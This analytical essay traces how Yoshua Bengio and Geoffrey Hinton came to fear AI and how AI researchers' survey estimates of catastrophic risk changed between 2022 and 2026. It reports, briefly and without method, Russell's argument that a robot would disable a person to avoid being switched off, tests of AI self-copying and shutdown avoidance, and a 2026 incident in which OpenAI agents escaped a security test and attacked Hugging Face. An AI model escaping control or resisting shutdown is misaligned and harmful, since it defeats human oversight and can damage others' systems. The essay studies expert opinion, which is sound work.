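Yoshua Bengio heard the case for worrying about AI from one of its best-known advocates more than three years before it alarmed him. He and Geoffrey Hinton have given interviews about AI for long enough that we can compare their old statements with their later accounts of what they used to think. The dates can also rule out some causes. If a researcher became worried in March, a talk he first heard in May can't have caused the worry.

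### What Bengio said before ChatGPT

Both men signed an open letter about AI research that the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with dangers from new technology, published in January 2015. A blog post, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015), cited their signatures, among others, as support for the fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. But according to Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist, in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, the letter was meant to calm public hysteria. So we can't tell from the signatures how worried either man was. Around the same time, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) presented Bengio as one of several leading researchers who were not worried about machines far more intelligent than people, though the reporter noted that he left the distant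 future open.

A year later, Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, asked Bengio about the danger. Bengio said that machines were still dumb, that they improved only slowly and in narrow ways, and that he worried more about people misusing AI than about computers taking over. He named military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. He also said that a machine would understand language if it could read a paragraph and answer any question about it roughly as a person would, and that "we are still far from that."

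Readers of the interview disagreed about what Bengio thought. V_V (2016), in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, concluded on the forum LessWrong that he had joined the public sceptics. Another user replied that Bengio thought advanced AI was far off but approved of people studying its long-term safety. David Krueger, then a PhD student in Bengio's lab, wrote that he had spoken with Bengio about the issue several times and that Bengio "has moved" on it. Krueger was comparing the interview with the Popular Science article of the year before. He didn't say how far Bengio had moved, but he was well placed to notice a change, and he wrote this about six years before ChatGPT was released.

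In January 2017 Bengio attended a conference on making AI beneficial, also organised by the Future of Life Institute. Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, recorded that the discussions of safe AI had left "a strong impression" on Bengio and that he had found Stuart Russell's technical proposals inspiring. He agreed when Conn suggested that he hadn't thought about AI safety quite as much before, and added that the conference had been useful for a grant he was working on. He also signed the principles that came out of the conference. One was that designers should be able to assure that highly autonomous systems share human values. He objected only to the word "assure" and would have preferred that designers promise to do their best.

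In Ford's *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of interviews, he still would not say when machines might match people. He called it "useless to guess a date" and said only that it would not happen in the next few years.

The best evidence of Bengio's views before ChatGPT comes from a Facebook argument in the autumn of 2019, which a forum user copied out as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook at the time and had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, had written an article with the neuroscientist Tony Zador dismissing fears of an AI takeover. The article, *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), appeared on 26 September, and The Next Web reported the argument on 10 October in *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019), so most of the argument probably took place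 between those dates.

Russell gave the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off and the robot can disable that person first, its best strategy includes doing so. Bengio asked LeCun to answer this and later summarised the case on both sides. He thought everything depended on whether people could give machines the right values. He wrote that it was not clear they could, but that it was reasonable to think they would be able to in the future. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell, with human survival at stake, was not. He told another participant that such machines would not exist "tomorrow".

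### Reading *Human Compatible* without converting

Russell's *Human Compatible* came out in the same weeks. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that reading and evaluating the book before publication made him more aware that people might lose control of superhuman machines. He says he understood the argument "intellectually" but did not take in what it meant for him and his career, and still believed AI research was, on balance, heading in a good direction.

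The 2019 debate shows that Bengio understood the argument at the time, well enough to restate it to a hostile audience, and didn't think it called for urgent action. From the essay alone, we might suspect him of remembering his present opinion as an old one, as the students in Goethals and Reckman's busing experiment did. The book that persuaded Judea Pearl had little effect on Bengio, and his case is on record only because he later became worried anyway.

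Bengio gives two reasons for having set the argument aside. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, leaving plenty of time to enjoy the benefits first. He also says that people want to see themselves as good, which makes it painful for researchers to believe their work might be destructive. The first reason fits his interviews of 2016 and 2018 and his part in the 2019 debate. The second is harder to check. In 2019 he was willing to discuss the subject, and told LeCun that it was not too early to start thinking about it. Perhaps he could discuss the danger as a research problem without letting it affect how he felt about his own work, but the only evidence for that is his own account.

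He may also be too hard on his earlier self. In the essay he says that he had looked the other way on misuse and catastrophe, and that it had never crossed his mind that some code should not be in everyone's hands. But misuse was the danger he stressed in 2016, and in 2019 he asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would "unleash dangerous AIs in the world", which is close to the same thought. The essay also leaves out the 2017 conference, although it thanks Krueger among others. Like the students who had taken Conway and Ross's study-skills course, Bengio seems to remember a worse starting point than he had, though his error is much milder. His views did change greatly between 2016, when he joked that his field should be called artificial stupidity, and the essay.

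### The order of events in early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to the essay, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he had grown more and more impressed because it had mastered language, which he had not expected. This part of his account is the easiest to believe, because in 2016 he had publicly described what a machine would have to do to show that it understood language, and ChatGPT could do something very similar.

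For more than two years, Bengio had been working on a new way to train large neural networks, which he hoped would give them the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call system 2. Few other people knew about this work. He had thought of such reasoning as one of many remaining obstacles to human-level AI. Then ChatGPT seemed to have overcome most of the others, and GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, made progress on reasoning too, so he began to think that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. Thousands of other researchers tried ChatGPT that winter without having a project like his, so it may have changed Bengio's views more than it would change those of a colleague who knew the same arguments.

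On 22 March, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, which asked AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months. Bengio was one of its leading signatories. The essay mentions the letter before it says that he "started reading more about AI safety" and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. If the events happened in that order, this further reading cannot explain why he signed, and would be a justification he found afterwards.

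However, Bengio's essay is not in chronological order. Before he discusses the letter, he explains why digital machines might soon surpass people, and credits Hinton with explaining this well in a talk in Cambridge in May, about two months after the letter. In the passage about the letter, he mentions AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal by taking a series of actions on the internet. AutoGPT came out on 30 March, about a week after the letter. He arranged these points by subject, as most people would, so we can't be sure that the reading appears in chronological order either. He gives no date for it, and it could have begun in January.

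Hinton's talk and AutoGPT therefore probably did not cause Bengio to sign the letter. They may still have made him more worried afterwards, since he says his concern grew gradually through the winter and spring. He could also have met Hinton's argument before May, although he told TIME that the two reached their conclusions without talking to each other. He cites the Cambridge talk to tell readers where to find a good statement of the argument, and he may have first thought of it elsewhere.

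The timing of the reading matters less than it first appears, because Bengio had reached a weaker version of the same conclusion in 2019. He then thought it unclear whether people could control very capable machines, and in 2023 he wrote that they did not yet know how. That was a modest change, but his estimate of how much time was left had changed far more, from decades or centuries to as little as five years. The dates fit the suggestion that Russell's argument could alarm him only once he believed that the machines were coming soon.

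We should not rely too heavily on the exact estimates, because Bengio's two accounts of them differ. *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, says that ChatGPT and GPT-4 cut his estimate from 20–100 years to 5–20 years, while the essay describes the old estimate as "decades to centuries". He is 95% confident of the new range in one text and 90% confident in the other. He refused to give any estimate in 2018, so there is no earlier figure to check his memory against. But the change in his estimate is much larger than these discrepancies.

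Other people's reports can also introduce errors. On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He wrote the essay partly to deny saying this to the BBC or anyone else. He had said that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers around doing good through AI.

### How the grandson moved to the start of the story

Near the end of the 2023 essay, after describing how he changed his mind, Bengio mentions a 20-month-old grandchild whom he loves very much. He says he cannot ignore his feelings for the boy and for the many other people whose lives might be affected. His grandson seems to be one reason he can't put the worry aside, but he does not say in the essay that the boy started it.

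The order is different in a TED talk from April 2025, published as *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (2025). Bengio says that in January 2023 he was playing with his new toy, ChatGPT, while his grandson Clarence played with "the same old toys". He then realised that AI was advancing faster than he had expected, and saw how it could go wrong. In the other 2025 talk, discussed earlier, he goes further and presents the thought of his children and grandchild as the turning point.

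| | Evidence from the time | Essay, August 2023 | TED talk, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on AI safety, 2017 | Discussions left a strong impression | No mention | No mention in the story |
| Russell's argument, 2019 | Bengio restated it accurately | He understood it but did not change course | No mention in the story |
| First weeks with ChatGPT | No dated statement | He looked for failures, then grew impressed | He was excited, then saw that progress was faster than expected |
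| Doubt that anyone can control advanced AI | Already present in 2019, with some optimism | A firm conclusion, which he describes after the letter | Part of what he realised in January, before the letter |
| Grandson | Born around December 2021 | Near the end, as a reason the worry persists | In the room when the worry begins |

The scene with Clarence could well have happened. If he was 20 months old in August 2023, he was about 13 months old in January, which is old enough to play with toys and falls within the month or two that the essay mentions. The scene also suits the talk unusually well, because Bengio had opened with a story about his son Patrick learning to read from letter blocks, and the old toys recall that story. A speaker has good reason to choose such a memory over one of reading papers in an office, so we can infer little from his choice about which of the two mattered more.

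The TED talk also changes the order of the reasoning. In his 2023 essay, Bengio discussed the letter before his conclusion about control, which he connected with further reading. In the 2025 talk, he said he had seen the problem in January and signed the letter two months later, which makes a neater story. Either version could be right, since the essay isn't strictly chronological. The essay is probably the better guide to his reasoning because he wrote it within months of the events and for readers who knew the field, though he may have been readier by 2025 to talk about his family.

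Bengio's grandson Clarence was about a year old when ChatGPT came out, and Bengio says thoughts of catastrophe did not trouble him before 2023. So neither having a grandson nor knowing Russell's argument was enough to make him worry. Either may still have been a necessary cause that had no effect until something else happened.

### Hinton's pessimism in 2015

Many people were surprised when Hinton left Google in May 2023. A writer in the London Review of Books found it extraordinary how recently he seemed to have changed his mind. Hinton later described himself to The New Yorker as "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks".

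The New Yorker had also quoted Hinton almost eight years earlier, in *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. At a conference in London, Hinton told Bostrom that he did not expect AI of the kind they were discussing before 2070, and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". When Bostrom asked whether he meant that it would not be a force for good, Hinton replied that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Asked why he then did the research, he said that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

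The reporter then asked whether people could control such an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. A baby can control its mother because biology has wired her to respond, he said, but in general less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. In *The godfather of AI*, Lazarus (2023) reports that Hinton made the same argument with the same example in May 2023, this time as a reason for fear.

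Hinton also told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat" until recently. By 2015 he had thought about it enough to have an argument ready. But he probably did ignore it in practice, since he expected the danger to arrive in 55 years, when he would be over 120, and went on with the work. He still counts as a convert, though not because someone showed him why intelligent machines are hard to control. He had already accepted that for at least seven and a half years.

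### Which of Hinton's reasons came early enough?

Hinton's main reasons for changing his mind concern how good digital intelligence is. He told Lazarus that he had been shocked when Google's large language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. He concluded that digital intelligence might be much better than the human kind and that, if so, it would replace us. He also often mentioned GPT-4's breadth of knowledge and the way digital copies share what they learn. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports that he contrasted this sharing with the slow and painful process of teaching someone quantum mechanics. According to Fortune (2023), he told the BBC that, as far as he could tell, chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people.

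Google announced PaLM in April 2022 and advertised its ability to explain jokes. Hinton worked there and may have seen it earlier, so he could have had this shock a year before he left. He also told Lazarus that for 49 of the 50 years he had worked on AI, he believed that brains were better than anything he could build. He may not have meant these numbers literally, but if he did, he changed his mind in the year before May 2023, which fits PaLM quite well.

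The timing fits GPT-4 less well. Hinton said in the Lazarus interview on 1 May 2023 that he had been unable to sleep for months, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 less than seven weeks earlier. If AI was what kept him awake, as the context suggests, and if "months" meant more than two, then he was already worried when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 would have confirmed his fear and given him an example that interviewers would recognise.

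| What Hinton cited in 2023 | When he could have known it | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Less intelligent things seldom control more intelligent ones | By November 2015, when he said so | Why he thinks superior machines would be dangerous |
| Copies of a model can share what they learn | Long before 2022 | Why digital intelligence might surpass brains |
| PaLM explained a joke | April 2022, or somewhat earlier at Google | Why he thought such machines were closer than he had believed |
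| GPT-4's general knowledge | March 2023 | The same, but possibly too late to have started the worry |
| His age | He turned 75 in December 2022 | Why he left Google |

The last row covers why Hinton left Google, not why he came to worry about AI. He gave Lazarus three reasons: he was 75 and found technical work harder, he could praise the company more credibly from outside, and he wanted to avoid censoring himself. Brown reports that Hinton gave his age as part of the reason, along with his change of mind about digital intelligence. His reasons for leaving don't explain why he thinks machines may surpass us, but they help explain why he spoke out in May 2023 and not a year earlier. Observers who used his resignation to date his change of mind were probably dating his retirement instead, and he may have changed his mind several months earlier.

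### One account or several?

News stories often present a single turning point. Information Age titled its report on a public conversation in Toronto later in 2023 *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*. But in the article, Hinton's remark that "we were history" follows a passage about how quickly neural networks share information, which the writer describes as another moment of revelation. It is unclear whether one of these moments convinced him or both did.

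Both could have contributed to Hinton's worry, because they support different steps of the same argument. PaLM's explanation of the joke was evidence that a digital system could understand something subtle. The ease of copying such systems suggested that they could learn far more than any person, and GPT-4 seemed to be doing so already. If such machines are likely to surpass us soon, then the old point about mothers and babies implies that they are dangerous. Hinton needs something like all of these reasons to get from PaLM's explanation of a joke to the conclusion that AI could end humanity.

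However, Hinton could have put the argument together to justify a worry he already had. The point about copying is the strongest reason to suspect this. Engineers had long trained many copies of a network at once and combined what they learned, and Hinton knew far more about this than most people. He already knew it in 2015, when he still expected to wait until 2070. Perhaps PaLM made him see an old fact differently, or perhaps he was already alarmed when he looked for an explanation. According to the New Statesman, he told an audience in Cambridge that he had long believed machine intelligence could not surpass biological intelligence. If he held that belief firmly, he had little reason to ask what copying implied until something made him doubt it.

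Hinton also had a theory of how scientists change their minds. He told Ford that most computer vision researchers had thought neural networks were nonsense until 2012, when two of his students won a major competition with almost half the error rate of the best rival systems. Within two years, he said, they had all switched, which was "what should happen in science". His own story about PaLM follows the same pattern, since a machine does something a scientist thought it couldn't and the scientist changes his mind. Nisbett and Wilson would suspect him of applying this theory to himself instead of remembering what happened, but he may be right about scientists, himself included. His story about the joke is slightly more credible because the joke was an odd thing to name. In May 2023 nearly anyone guessing what had alarmed him would have said ChatGPT or GPT-4, but he chose an older, less famous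 system and one particular thing it did.

### What the dates leave open

For both men, the dates are most useful for ruling out causes. Hinton's Cambridge talk came too late to be a reason for Bengio's signature, and GPT-4 probably came too late to have started Hinton's worry. Both men also knew the argument about control for years without acting on it, so that argument alone was not enough to make either of them act.

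The dates are much less useful for choosing among the events that came early enough. Between November 2022 and March 2023, Bengio tried ChatGPT, saw GPT-4, reconsidered his own research and spent time with his grandson, while people around him talked about AI constantly. Any of these could have mattered, and so could the conversations with Krueger and the conference with Russell years before. The latest event before the change may not be the cause, since an influence can take a long time to have an effect. We also don't know exactly when either man changed his mind, only when he first said or did something that showed it. In the year between PaLM and his resignation, Hinton could have spent months worrying privately, or months thinking little about the risk.

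Better records would reduce the uncertainty. If Hinton had written to a friend in the summer of 2022 that a Google model had frightened him, we would know that the fear came before ChatGPT. But we would still have to take his word that the joke was the cause. Einstein's letter of 1899 has the same limitation.

Another way to test a proposed cause is to look for people who were exposed to it at the same time and did not change their minds. LeCun had worked with Hinton and Bengio for decades. He argued with Russell in the same 2019 thread as Bengio, and he saw ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the same months as the other two, but he did not become worried. So the argument and the models together cannot fully explain why Bengio and Hinton did. Either something else also influenced them, or they differed from LeCun in some way that made them respond differently.

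## Did the field's views move when AI systems improved?

Bengio, Hinton and LeCun are unusually prominent, so what changed or failed to change their minds may be a poor guide to the thousands of other researchers who tried ChatGPT that winter. Surveys can reach those researchers. Like a panel study, a survey that asks the field the same questions before and after a new system appears does not rely on anyone to remember or explain a change in their views.

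### The same questions in 2022, 2023 and 2024

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all its questions were identical to those in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. In one, researchers estimate the year by which there is an even chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In another, they estimate how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

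AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. Most of the 2024 figures in the table come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results.

| | Summer 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | Authors at two conferences | Authors at six conferences and journals | Authors at the same six |
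| Responses | 738 | 2,778 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Even chance that machines do every task better | 2059 or 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that every occupation can be automated | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Median probability of extinction or similar | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Portfolio gives 2059 for the first date in 2022, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, gives 2060.

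The two rows give dates for nearly the same achievement, yet in 2024 the dates were 56 years apart. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. The dates are therefore weak evidence of when such machines will arrive. They are more useful for tracking change, because any oddities in the wording were the same in each survey.

In the first survey, in 2016, researchers' forecast for when machines would do every task better than people was 2061. By 2022 it had come forward by only a year or two, although Russell's book and the language model GPT-3 had come out in that time. It came forward by 12 or 13 years in the next fourteen months, and by another five in the fourteen months after that. The forecast for automating every occupation also moved most between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that interval, and the sudden change is what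 we would expect if they had shocked the field.

Researchers' median estimate of the probability of extinction stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023, while their forecast dates became much earlier. The estimate doubled only in the following survey, when the dates moved less. If a sudden improvement in AI were enough to make researchers worry, the estimate and the dates should have moved together.

### Why earlier dates need not mean higher risk

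The extinction question sets no time limit, so a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of disaster whenever such machines arrive will answer 5% whether she expects them in 2060 or 2047. One version asks about the next hundred years, but that period includes both dates. If her forecast moves from 2060 to 2047, she may still become far more alarmed, because a danger 24 years away calls for action sooner than one 38 years away. Bengio's change was largely of this kind, so a survey that asked him only for the probability of eventual extinction might have missed much of it.

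The surveys also asked what pace of AI development over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic, a closer measure of whether they want action now. The share who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9% by December 2024. Overall, 34% preferred a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

People who expect advanced AI soon tend to worry more, but the link is modest. In Field's survey of AI experts, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research, was "too far away to be worth worrying about". Those who agreed were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of 0.33. So opinions about how far away AGI is account for about 11% of the variation in opinions about its danger, and most of the disagreement must come from other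 factors.

The median can also stay the same when a minority of researchers become much more worried. Suppose that 1,000 researchers in a field of 20,000 each raised their estimate from 1% to 21%. The field's average would rise by one percentage point, and the median might not move. Yet those 1,000 people would be enough to account for many interviews and blog posts. An unchanged median in 2023 is therefore compatible with all the conversions that people described that year, though it is evidence that the typical researcher did not convert.

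For similar reasons, the doubling of the median by 2024 may overstate the change. People like round numbers, so the median tends to stay at 5% until slightly more than half the respondents answer 10% or more, and then jumps. In 2023, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. In 2024 the figure was 51% across three wordings combined. The average answer to the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Concern probably increased, but by much less than a doubling. Opinions still varied widely. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the 2024 respondents put the probability at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more.

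Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such figures come from no validated method and make vague intuitions look precise. This is a strong objection to treating 10% as a forecast, but a weaker one to using the answers to detect changes in opinion, because a vague intuition can still grow stronger. The change has to be large enough to stand out from the vagueness, though, and a two-point rise in the average barely is.

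### Different people each time

Each AI Impacts survey drew on researchers who had published in a particular year, rather than following a fixed group, and the 2023 survey widened the pool from two conferences to six conferences and journals. Results can therefore differ between surveys without anyone changing their mind. As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 established researchers put the risk at 12% on average and never reconsider, and another 10,000 people who grew up with ChatGPT join the field and put it at 20%, the field's average rises from 12% to 16%.

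The people who reply may also differ from those who don't. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead author, Katja Grace, defends the 2023 sample against the concern that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey. She also looked at respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median estimate was 5%, the same as everyone else's.

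That is good evidence that committed worriers did not inflate the figure. It also suggests that many respondents had hardly considered the subject before someone asked them for a probability. They may be like the people Converse described, whose survey answers do not reflect a settled attitude. If so, their 5% may only mean "unlikely, but who knows", and a new chatbot would have little opinion to change.

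Grace's checks were on the 2023 survey. The response rate then fell from 15% to 10%, and we can't assume that the people who didn't respond would have answered like those who did. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the venues the survey draws from. These researchers see new systems first, so if capability shocks change minds, the surveys may be least reliable for the people whose views change most.

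### The same people, nine months apart

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the problem of changing respondents by surveying the same people again. Its panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions). In the summer of 2025 the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, on which credit cards rate 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. It repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

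The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among the 264 participants who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These are small shifts for nine months of rapid progress, but 15% of participants raised their estimates by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. A survey of new respondents each time would have shown only the small change in the averages.

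The question measures importance, and electricity was important without being a catastrophe. Someone can move from 7 to 9 on Silver's scale out of enthusiasm alone. In the same survey, 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

The panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. The institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the institute had not asked the panel this question in the first survey, so the answers can't show whether the date had moved.

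The panel's median expert also expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability, up from a starting point of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a result close to that forecast: 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Researchers could compare the participants who answered before that day with those who answered after it, as political scientists did with Trump's conviction. Only three days of the survey remained, though, so the second group may be very small.

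### Surveys around the July 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face. Ideally, the same researchers would have been surveyed about catastrophic risk in June and again in August, but only a survey from before the attack exists. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's next round put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article dates the question to late spring and defines a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population.

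The panel's 2% and the AI Impacts survey's 10% can't be used to show that concern fell, because the panel answered a narrower question and includes many people who do not work on AI. The AI Impacts question covered permanent loss of power as well as death, and it would count a disaster in 2070, while the panel's question would not.

The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October, after the break-ins, but there is no earlier round to compare it with. Nearly four in ten wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which probably describes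 the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. These figures can't be reliably compared with the 34% who preferred a slower pace in December 2024, because the questions and recruitment differed. Even if they had matched, 103 respondents would be too few to detect a modest rise, since the margin of error on "nearly four in ten" is about nine points either way.

Most of the other material from that autumn is interviews. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the non-profit Palisade Research filmed 22 current and former employees of leading AI companies and had released 12 of the interviews. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its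 own contacts and acknowledges that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

The attack on Hugging Face can't have raised the median to 10%, because the AI Impacts respondents had answered 19 months before it. Readers could easily mistake the results for a reaction to the break-ins because they were published in September 2026, amid the alarm.

The Forecasting Research Institute questions its panel every month, so it could supply the missing data by asking about catastrophe again. It has also started a dashboard that tracks the same kind of risk in close to real time, but language models produce those forecasts. A jump there would show how AI models respond to the news, not whether researchers had changed their views.

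### Four months of argument

If arguments change experts' minds, we should be able to observe the change. In 2022, before ChatGPT, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of disasters that might kill much or all of humanity. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, biological weapons, nuclear war and related subjects. Over four months, participants forecast alone, then with others from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, its design rewarded participants for persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

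The participants exchanged millions of words without converging. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive version, which it published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In it, 22 people, some very concerned about AI and some very sceptical, worked through their disagreement over eight weeks. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither side had moved substantially towards the other.

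Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was independent testers finding out whether an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Averaged over both possible answers, learning the result would close the gap between the groups by about one percentage point out of twenty. Such an average is bound to be small when one answer is unlikely, even if that answer would change someone's mind a great deal. The sceptics were also predicting their own reactions, and Trump's supporters predicted theirs badly.

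The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics thought there was a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing, within a thousand years. The concerned group said 40%. So the sceptics accepted that AI could be disastrous but did not expect a disaster this century, which is close to what Bengio believed before 2023.

### Why arguments may work better elsewhere

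Field's participants hardly changed their views, possibly because they had little time to read. But people in the institute's projects had weeks or months and a reason to try hard, and their views also changed little. This is the best evidence so far that arguments about AI risk seldom change the minds of experienced people who already hold a considered opinion.

However, most participants, at least in the second project, had probably already met the main arguments. An argument that had convinced an AI expert in 2015 would register as no change in 2022, as would one that a sceptic had already heard and rejected. These tests measure the effect of going over an argument again, but persuaders usually want to know the effect of hearing it for the first time, as many of Gates's interviewees were.

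Participants also heard both sides. A sceptic might be persuaded by the case for danger and then persuaded back by a teammate's reply, and the final figures would show neither change. Superforecasters also earned that title largely by relying on how often similar things have happened before and resisting dramatic stories. Human extinction has never happened, so this habit gives them a very low starting estimate, which an argument has to overcome.

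Timing may have mattered most, because the tournament took place when most people thought advanced AI was remote. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) later compared participants' forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. An argument that begins "suppose machines soon outdo us at most tasks" was unlikely to persuade people who doubted that machines would soon match top students at mathematics. The same argument might persuade more people now, but nobody seems to have repeated the tournament.

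### From ChatGPT to Hinton's departure

AI Impacts called the fourteen months between its 2022 and 2023 surveys "eventful". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. A letter asking for a six-month pause followed on 22 March, and on 1 May news came out that Hinton had left Google. On 30 May, many leading researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

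Any of these events could have brought the expected dates forward or persuaded individual researchers to worry. The surveys give a single number for each question, the difference between two answers, which we can write as

change = effect of the new models + effect of the letters + effect of Hinton + effect of asking different people

One equation with four unknowns has infinitely many solutions. The new models could account for the whole shift in views, or for half of it, with Hinton accounting for the rest.

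The dates in the table still suggest, somewhat weakly, that the models changed researchers' views. The pause letter and Hinton's interviews were mainly about danger, so if they had been the main influence, estimates of danger should have risen most. Instead, estimates of how fast AI would progress rose, and a working chatbot is direct evidence about that. But Hinton also said publicly that he now expected such machines much sooner, so a researcher could have taken an earlier date from him.

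The events also caused one another. The letter asked companies to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and would hardly have been written without that model. Hinton spoke out partly because of what models could do. So even if we knew that a researcher became worried on reading Hinton's interview, GPT-4 would be among the causes, because it helped prompt him to speak. Someone trying to persuade researchers would want to know whether Hinton could have had the same effect without the models. We can't learn this from any 2023 survey, because everyone who heard from Hinton that spring did so after ChatGPT's release.

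A monthly survey of the same researchers would have shown whether their views moved in the 15 weeks between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, before either letter was published and before Hinton resigned. Some doubt would remain, because a slow response to ChatGPT, like Bengio's, could show up in April and look like a response to the first letter.

Some researchers at Google had used powerful language models before the public did. If AI capability made researchers worry, these people should have begun to worry earlier, and ChatGPT should have surprised them less. Dated messages and internal discussions could show whether this happened, if companies kept them and would release them. A better test would be for a company to offer an unreleased model to some members of a group of outside researchers, chosen at random, and ask the whole group about AI risk before and after. Researchers with and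 without access would have read the same news and heard the same famous people, so any difference between the groups would be due to the model.

Several events again came close together in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, other companies then admitted to similar incidents, and METR published troubling details in August. OpenAI's new model Astra followed in early September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning soon afterwards. His former colleague Evan Hubinger then wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, could not tell why Hubinger's post drew such a strong reaction, since AI insiders had said such things before. He wondered whether it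 was the timing, so soon after the attack, or the cheerful exclamation mark.

This time, though, a panel was already answering questions every month. In August there were break-ins but no resignation, and most of the famous warnings came in September. If the institute asked its experts about catastrophe in both months, their answers could show whether the attack had changed their views before the warnings began.

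## How much is owed to colleagues, and what keeps people from saying so?

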